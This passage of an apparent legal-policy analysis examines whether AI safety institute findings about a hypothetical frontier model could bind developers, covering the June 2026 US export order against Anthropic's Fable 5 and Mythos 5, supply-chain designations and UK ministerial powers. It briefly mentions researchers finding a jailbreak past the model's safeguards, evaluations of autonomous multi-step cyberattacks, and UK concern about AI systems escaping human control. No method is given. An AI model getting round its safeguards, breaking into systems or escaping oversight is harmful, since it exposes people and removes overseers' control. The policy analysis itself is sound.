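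Compton reported that technology executives signed a separate voluntary accord in September 2026, around the time of a White House summit. Breaking a voluntary accord may embarrass a company, but a court would not ordinarily enforce one unless the parties had meant to make a contract and each had given something in exchange. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, but the promise gave the government no new power to make them do it.

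The Federal Trade Commission takes action against companies that deceive consumers, and these might include a company that publicly promised to follow CAISI's findings and then secretly ignored them. But the company's legal duty would be to avoid deceiving people, and it could usually meet that duty by openly withdrawing the promise.

### When another law adopts NIST's work

The main reply to the view that CAISI's findings are only advice is that NIST's purely technical work can become compulsory when somebody else adopts it. NIST publishes a handbook of requirements for commercial scales, petrol pumps and other measuring devices, but cannot compel anyone to follow it. Most states adopt the handbook into their own law, and their inspectors enforce it. They can take a petrol pump out of service for failing to meet a tolerance in the handbook.

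In the best-known federal example, NIST develops security standards for federal computer systems, and Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce make them compulsory for federal agencies. A 2006 standard sets minimum security requirements, which agencies must meet by choosing safeguards from a NIST catalogue. NIST's engineers write the catalogue, but agencies have to use it because of the statute and the Secretary's decision.

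These are general standards, whereas a declaration about M would be a finding about one product. NIST makes such findings too. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information must generally use products validated against a NIST standard. Private laboratories test each product, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and decide whether to issue a validation certificate. NIST's judgement about a single piece of software can therefore change what the government may lawfully use.

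Contracts can also bind private companies to NIST standards. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication. A contractor that ignores it may breach its contract, although NIST itself cannot punish anyone.

Something similar is happening with AI. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, state legislatures are pointing companies towards voluntary frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A 2025 Texas law, for example, gives companies a possible defence if they discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The law rewards companies for following such guidance but doesn't require them to.

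In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would make the framework compulsory for federal agencies, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A president could probably achieve much of the same by executive order. In 2017, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework, which had been voluntary. An Act would be harder for a later president to undo. Agencies have to follow the president's lawful instructions, but private companies do not, so making the framework compulsory for companies would take a statute or a contract.

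Adopting the AI framework would still not make a finding about M binding. The framework is a guide to identifying, measuring and managing risks, and each organisation using it decides how much risk to accept. However, NIST advises in the framework that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones. If a law required M's developer to follow the framework, a CAISI finding could be good evidence that M presented such risks. The developer would first judge whether it did, and a regulator or court might later disagree.

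The adoption examples show that Congress could give CAISI's findings legal force without making CAISI a regulator. It could pass a law requiring developers to suspend any model that CAISI finds has crossed a stated threshold, much as agencies must now avoid encryption products that NIST has not validated. Congress has not passed such a law. The nearest existing power is probably the Secretary of Commerce's authority over federal information security. On NIST's advice, the Secretary might issue a compulsory standard that keeps models like M off federal systems, if there were a good security reason. Federal agencies would then have to stop using M, but its developer could still run M in its own data centres and use it to build the next model.

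## The view that findings bind through other officials: the US export order of June 2026

A finding with no legal force of its own can still lead to a binding order if an official with the necessary power acts on it. In the United States the obvious official is the Secretary of Commerce, who is in charge of both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that controls exports. If CAISI declared that M could do a research engineer's work unaided, the Secretary might restrict M the same day, and M's developer would gain little by objecting that CAISI is not a regulator.

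One large case offers a test of this view. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to two new models without a licence. Anthropic treated the order as binding and obeyed within hours. It is much less clear that a CAISI finding contributed to the order, or that Lutnick had the power he claimed.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

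On the day of the order, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic left the models up, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

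The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a specified export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that often precedes a new regulation. The department has sent them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

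Lutnick's letter was far broader. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any country, or to release it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. He did express a general fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

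Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company was complying but disagreed with the decision. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It considered the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could already do what it made possible.

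### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a statute and a regulation, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Secretary sets controls on exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. These can include "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* makes it unlawful to violate an order issued under the Act, so if Lutnick's order was valid, Anthropic's duty to obey it came from Congress.

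The regulation is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will serve certain countries' military intelligence. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups that include Iran and North Korea. The definitions are fairly narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use is developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on weapons and other listed military items in support of such an organisation.

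Neither text mentions CAISI. Under the statute, officials who identify an emerging technology must draw on several kinds of information, including public material, intelligence and the advice of Commerce's technical advisers. That information could include a CAISI report. The regulation does not specify what evidence of risk the bureau needs. A CAISI finding might therefore help to justify an export order, but neither text required Lutnick to have one or to act on it if he did.

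### Partial release and withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had determined appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

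Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Anthropic later said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do three things:

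- look for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the commitments in more detail. The company would give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government testing and research.

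These promises have stronger backing than the voluntary memoranda of 2024. If Anthropic now refused to cooperate on a future model, Lutnick could respond with another licence requirement, although he would again need legal grounds for it. This threat makes CAISI more likely to get to test a model like M, but the published conditions contain no promise to act on the results.

At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the pathway in Executive Order 14409 (S&P Global, 2026). That pathway is voluntary, so Kessler was relying on export law.

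### What CAISI contributed

The concern about Fable 5 seems to have started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. It is unclear whether officials had asked for the tests, though Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing the release also found a workaround.

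Someone in government presumably checked Amazon's work. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports a White House official as saying that officials had run the findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". This account needs some caution because it is second-hand and comes from a news summary. If it is right, officials went to an intelligence agency for their technical check, although the Commerce Department has its own testers.

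Kessler gave a different impression at the July hearing. He said that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not from a phone call. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessments were handled elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. He was describing how the department divides its work. In S&P Global's account, he did not say that CAISI had found the model dangerous or that Lutnick had read anything CAISI wrote. That CAISI assessed Fable 5 and Lutnick acted on the result is a natural inference from his testimony, but he is not reported to have said so.

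Transformer reported that CAISI was "only peripherally involved". Its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people with access to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order.

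When the controls ended, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the company had an interest in publishing it. Anthropic did not say when CAISI had tested the old safeguards. If CAISI had reached that opinion by 12 June, Lutnick restricted a product whose safeguards his own testers thought very good. If CAISI reached it during the negotiations, the opinion may have helped persuade him to lift the order.

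Fable 5 had undergone government testing before its launch. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, the UK institute and private organisations, which together with its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Whatever form that approval took, it did not protect Anthropic three days later, so a developer cannot rely on a favourable test to keep its model on the market.

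Kessler's testimony, on the most generous reading, would prove that a CAISI finding can lead to a binding order within days, which is the most the view needs. The finding would still have been evidence, as a surveyor's report is, because Lutnick was free to disregard it. Transformer's account would prove that the Secretary can issue an export order without giving much weight to CAISI, so a finding about M might make no difference either way. If CAISI's tests came late, Anthropic's account would prove that a finding can help a developer escape a restriction.

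The three accounts are compatible. CAISI may have tested the model early, had little say on 12 June and become useful once officials needed a technical reason to back down. This seems the most likely sequence, but the department has not made it easy to check. On 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick which evaluations lay behind the order and who had prepared them (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In a letter of 3 August, five senators were still asking what parts CAISI, the National Security Agency and other bodies play in such decisions (U.S. Senate, 2026).

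### Whether Lutnick had the power

A finding can bind through another official only if that official's order is lawful. Three days after the US export order arrived, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that there was at least a "facially plausible" legal framework for it. But he and several other lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

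Export law covers some technology that never crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a deemed export. This rule applies only if the company releases the technology. A member of the public who uses Fable 5 receives answers to questions, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let someone run a copy, stay on servers that the user cannot see into.

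Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown pointed out that these opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

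The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can obtain some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it enough questions and training a rival model on the answers. This is called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares it to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like its source code, but the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If laborious reverse engineering does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

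Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. They infer that the department did not already have this power. The inference is fairly weak, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and only the House had passed this one. The bureau's own opinions are better evidence.

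To get around this problem, Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves count as technology, which export rules define to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. Users plainly do receive the answers. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify the controlled items to which they contributed, so Rozenshtein's theory would fit a narrower order better. The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since they probably did receive the technology itself.

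A separate problem is that the regulation concerns military intelligence in named countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, including, for example, a schoolteacher in Norway. Lutnick could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, and that the regulation covers the listed countries' intelligence services "wherever located". That is reasonable, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any sensitive product sold online. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its fear, but knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these grounds to restrict every foreign person.

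The statute lets the Secretary control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) describes a process in which several departments take part and the public can comment. The four House members asked whether the department had followed this process. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that is-informed letters do not require one. That may be correct under the regulation, but under the statute's wording an is-informed letter seems to be a quick way to control technology that officials have already identified, not a way to skip identifying it.

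The statute also has an exception that may help developers. It bars the Secretary from using this power over technology described in another law, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats this exception as part of sanctions law but not export law, even though Congress wrote it into the section that Lutnick cited. Whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials is an open question.

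A court might have answered some of these questions in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also raised the argument about informational materials.

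Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, as its lawyers recorded in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. The department can send a similar letter to another developer, and both sides can make the same arguments again. Congress has also limited how far courts may review export decisions.

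Even a lawful export order would do little about the main worry with M, because it controls only who may receive a model. M's developer could keep M in its own American data centres, let only citizens and permanent residents work with it, and go on building the next model without exporting anything. Losing its foreign researchers would slow the developer, perhaps badly, but the order would not forbid the research.

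### The Defense Production Act

The president might also act on a finding through the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to require reports on safety tests. Where national defence requires it, the Act also lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. After a finding about M, a president could use the Act to demand the developer's own test results, or to make the developer supply M to the Pentagon before its other customers.

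Using the Act to stop M would be harder, because Congress wrote it mainly to get things made and delivered. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and a government lawyer might stretch that authority to cover directing a developer's computing power away from M. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and critical to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A CAISI finding that M can do research does not address scarcity or supply.

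When Truman seized steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but his lawyers admitted that the government had not met them. A president who relied on the Act against an AI developer would also need to satisfy its conditions, however alarming the finding. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### Supply-chain-risk designations

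The government can also declare a company a risk to its supply chain, which shuts the company out of some or all government work. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic such a risk in early 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Beck (2026), in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

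Anthropic challenged designations under two different laws, with opposite results. In California, the judge had to decide whether the government's records justified its actions, and called those records "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Huamani, *Judge*, Associated Press, 2026). It found that the punishment was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

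On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

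The argument that won on appeal was about who controls a model, and the government could make it without any test of the model's capabilities. A finding that M had crossed a capability threshold might strengthen a designation by showing how much damage a hostile or careless developer could cause. In the California case, such a finding would have given the government more evidence, but it would not have answered the complaint that officials were punishing Anthropic for what it had said.

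## The view that findings bind through other officials: powers of UK ministers

British ministers hold several powers that a finding could help to justify. Parliament wrote each one for a particular problem, such as a hostile takeover or a flood, and a minister must show that the problem exists before using the power. If the UK institute declared that M could do a research engineer's work unaided, the declaration would supply some of the facts a minister needed, but rarely all of them, because most of these powers depend on who is buying, selling or using a technology as well as what it can do.

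### Takeovers and technology deals

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the Secretary of State examine, change or block a deal that threatens national security. The Investment Security Unit, now in the business department, does the detailed work. The Act applies when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. An investor usually gains control of a company when the investor's shares or votes rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%, or when the investor becomes able to materially influence the company's policy. Assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring the right to use it or to direct how others use it.

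The Secretary of State can call in a deal for review on a reasonable suspicion of risk. To make a final order, the Secretary of State must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that somebody has gained or is gaining control and that this creates a risk to national security. The order must also be necessary and proportionate. In July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That deal would not have transferred ownership of a company, so the Act could also cover a licence to use M's weights.

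In such a case, the institute's finding would help to explain why M was dangerous in the wrong hands. But the Secretary of State would still need a deal to make an order. A developer that trained M in its own data centre and used it there to build the next model would not have given anyone new control over anything. If an investor then bought 30% of the developer, an order would have to address the risk from that investor's control. It could keep the investor away from M's weights, but it probably could not stop research that the developer was already doing.

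### Export licences

Export control is closer to the power that Lutnick used. Officials in the business department, acting for the Secretary of State, license exports of listed military and dual-use items. They can also inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, much as the US Commerce Department does with an is-informed letter. They can do this if the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military, police or security forces in a country under an arms embargo. The rule on military, police and security forces has covered China since 2022. Exporting without the required licence can be a crime.

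Both grounds concern the customer's purpose. The institute might find that M could help design a dangerous pathogen, which would explain why a weapons programme would want M. Officials would still need intelligence, or at least a suspicious order, to connect a particular export with such a programme. A finding that M could do a research engineer's work would help them even less.

Ministers could avoid this difficulty by adding models like M to the list of controlled items. The Export Control Act 2002 allows new controls on grounds that include national security, and in 2024 the government listed certain quantum computers and chipmaking technologies. A finding could be more influential here, because officials would have to describe the models that need a licence and might use the institute's capability threshold to do it. The order would then bind exporters, although the minister who signed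 it could have set a different threshold.

British export law mostly applies when something leaves the country. Sending M's weights electronically from London to California would count as an export, so a listing would matter most to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The UK has no general equivalent of the American rule on deemed exports, so a developer could ordinarily let a foreign engineer work with M in a London office. It could also keep using M for its own research in Britain.

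### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a power better suited to urgent technical warnings, but it is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025 to strengthen the 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems of essential services such as hospitals and water companies. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and the Lords will return to the Bill on 7 December. Compliance Hub does not expect it to have much effect until around 2028, because ministers must first make further regulations.

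The Bill as introduced would let the Secretary of State give directions to a regulated organisation when a threat to its systems put national security at risk. The directions would have to be necessary and proportionate. An organisation that ignored them could face a penalty of up to the greater of £17 million and 10% of its worldwide turnover. If the institute found that agents running on M tended to break into computer systems, the Secretary of State might direct water companies to disconnect those agents from their pumps and valves, and the finding could be most of the evidence for doing so. The direction would bind the water companies but not M's developer.

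Ministers have considered going further. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in August 2026 they suggested they might ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. By early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) described as a kill switch. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was looking at how the Bill might deal with AI systems escaping human control, including how organisations could report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

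The government then proposed a new clause. Smith wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith argued that a developer could come within the Bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model.

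Smith's reading may be too wide. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a supplier as critical only if problems with the supplier's own systems could disrupt an essential service, with a significant effect on the economy or society. A developer whose chatbot drafted letters for an energy company would fall far short of this, though one whose agents helped run the electricity grid might qualify. The regulator would assess how much the service depended on the supplier, and even an extremely capable M might have no customers.

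If the clause becomes law and is as broad as Smith thinks, its main effect would be to make testing compulsory. The institute, or whoever did the tests, would no longer need the developer's permission. A bad result would still have no automatic consequence unless Parliament provided for one.

### Product safety and public contracts

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 concerns products that endanger people or property. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations about how businesses market and use products, and give authorities powers to enforce them. Because the Act defines a product as a tangible item, regulations could cover the software in a robot or a toy, but probably not a model that people reach over the internet. The Act also places no duty on M's developer until ministers make regulations. They might do so in response to a finding, but they could decline.

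The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which has governed new public procurements since February 2025, a public body may exclude a bidder that poses a threat to national security. Most bodies outside central government need a minister's agreement to use this ground. After an investigation, a minister can put a supplier on a debarment list, which can make exclusion compulsory for the kinds of contract the minister specifies. The supplier can challenge the decision in court.

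These provisions require a judgement about the supplier. A finding that M was good at research would describe the product, which a responsible company might have made. The institute would say more about the supplier if it found that the developer had hidden test results or let M run without proper controls. A department worried only about M could write security requirements into the contract and reject any bid that failed to meet them.

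### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 contains the broadest power. It lets the King, on ministers' advice, make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, such as banning an activity or seizing property. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious delay. The regulations could require a developer in Britain to switch M off. No government used this power in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

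An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, homelessness and disrupted supplies of food, energy or money. The person making the regulations must be satisfied that an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that the need for them is urgent, and that existing legislation might be too slow or too weak.

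If the institute found that agents running on M were spreading through hospital networks, ministers would have most of what they needed. The declaration about research engineering would be much weaker evidence. Because "situation" is a broad word, government lawyers could argue that M's existence was a situation threatening serious damage. They would still have to explain what M was likely to do, how this would harm people in Britain, and why the harm was close enough to be "about to occur".

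The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Temporary regulations like these would suit a government that wanted to stop M while Parliament passed an Act.

### What followed the Mythos evaluations

A finding can also influence people when no minister uses a statutory power. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave the AI Security Institute early access to it. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute had run the same hacking tests since 2023 and so could compare Mythos with older models on equal terms. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported some improvement on short hacking challenges and a significant improvement in multi-step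 simulated attacks.

In a second evaluation in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend.

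After the first evaluation, the Business Secretary reportedly issued an emergency advisory urging company leaders to strengthen their defences. This claim comes from a technology company's blog post, Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Safety Institute Finds Claude Mythos Can Execute Autonomous Enterprise Cyber Attacks*, so it needs some caution. A company could ignore such an advisory without breaking the law.

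The institute can also influence the rest of government in less visible ways. Besides informing regulators, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security, Transformer reported. By October 2026, government experts had used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software belonging to 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work and said the institute and the Centre were helping to plan the government's response to serious incidents involving AI agents. He did not attribute any of this to the Mythos evaluations, and the institute's alarming tests in July may have mattered as much as those evaluations.

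The evaluations did not oblige anyone to do these things. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release, and the institute's results did not legally require it to withhold the model. Narayan had no general power to order developers to withhold a system, so he appealed to them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

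Some organisations did have older duties that the evaluations may have made more demanding. The 2018 regulations require essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, having regard to the state of the art. If an AI model can carry out a long attack on its own, defences that were adequate in 2025 may not be now. A water company that ignored the institute's results and then suffered such an attack might struggle to persuade its regulator that it had done enough. The regulator would decide whether the company had broken the regulations, and any penalty would fall on the company, not on Anthropic.

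### Developers outside the UK

Most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies. Parliament can make laws for foreign companies, and the National Security and Investment Act already covers those that supply customers in Britain, so the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee slightly overstated the problem when it described these companies as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". Making a foreign company obey is harder. In October 2025, for example, Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

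Anthropic and OpenAI have offices and many customers in Britain, so they have much more to lose than 4chan and would probably obey most orders. But a British order to stop using M in a Texas data centre would be hard to enforce if the developer resisted, especially if the US government supported the developer.

Ministers can instead direct a foreign company's British customers, as they did with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In July 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre advised that new American sanctions had made Huawei's future equipment harder to trust. Ministers announced that operators would have to remove it from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, but they lacked a suitable power to compel this until Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. In October 2022, more than two years after the technical advice, the government gave 35 operators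 legally binding directions. The same approach could keep British companies from using an American AI model, but it would achieve nothing if M's developer used M only for its own research.

An order against a model would also deny British companies its benefits, including help in repairing weaknesses in their own software, while attackers abroad might still be able to use it. Smith argued that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cited a Centre for the Governance of AI study that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blamed regulatory friction.

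Ministers must also consider that the institute relies on developers to give it access to new models voluntarily. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks in talks with developers and the US government to keep that access, and that the institute was now testing new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If ministers banned a model that a developer had shared, the developer might be slower to share the next one. This gives ministers a reason not to act on a finding even when they have the power, and it helps explain why *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

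The government of the country where the developer keeps its computers could most easily stop M. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international limits on AI, but says the United States and China would need to take part. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during that presidency.

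## Whether Parliament and Congress should make findings binding

Parliament and Congress could pass laws that settle whether a finding binds anyone. Such a law might require a developer to stop using a model once the UK institute or CAISI declared that the model could do a research engineer's work unaided. It might instead give a minister a week to decide whether to stop the model's use. Politicians in both countries have proposed AI laws since 2024, but most of the proposals to establish one of the two bodies in law would keep its findings advisory.

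### The argument for a statute

US supporters of a statute mostly object to how officials decide now. The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was private and gave no reasons, and the dispute over it went through people with access to the president. Transformer pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, although many people think its technical staff are among the strongest in Washington.

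Anthropic itself has called for a government power to block unsafe deployment through a transparent statutory process. The company has reason to want one, because it knows officials can already take its products off the market under a law written for exports. A law written for AI would at least specify what officials had to prove.

No statute stops anyone from telephoning the president, and if the Secretary of Commerce makes the decision, business leaders will lobby the Secretary. But a statute can make the Secretary write down the facts behind an order and the legal test it meets, so that a judge can check them.

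British campaigners have the opposite worry, that ministers can do too little. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended powers to obtain models and information from developers, and to block the release of products that looked too dangerous. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In November 2026 the Commons business committee complained that Britain lacks a "power to stop", a complaint that is broadly part of the same campaign for statutory powers.

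A statutory right of access could have put American developers in breach of British law when they obeyed the White House and withheld models from the UK institute in September. They might still have withheld the models, because they would have had to disobey one government or the other, and the American government is their own.

A law also treats rivals alike. If M's developer paused its research voluntarily after a finding, a competitor with a similar model could overtake it, and the developer's shareholders would have good reason to object. A rule that applied to both companies would remove that reason, but a company in another country might still get ahead of both, which is one reason some supporters of national laws also want a treaty.

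### Measurement without punishment

Opponents of binding findings argue that developers are more candid with testers who cannot punish them. A cooperative developer can point out weaknesses that an outsider might take months to find. If a bad result could shut down a product, the developer's lawyers would want to approve every message to the testers, and its engineers would have a reason to show the testers as little as the law allowed.

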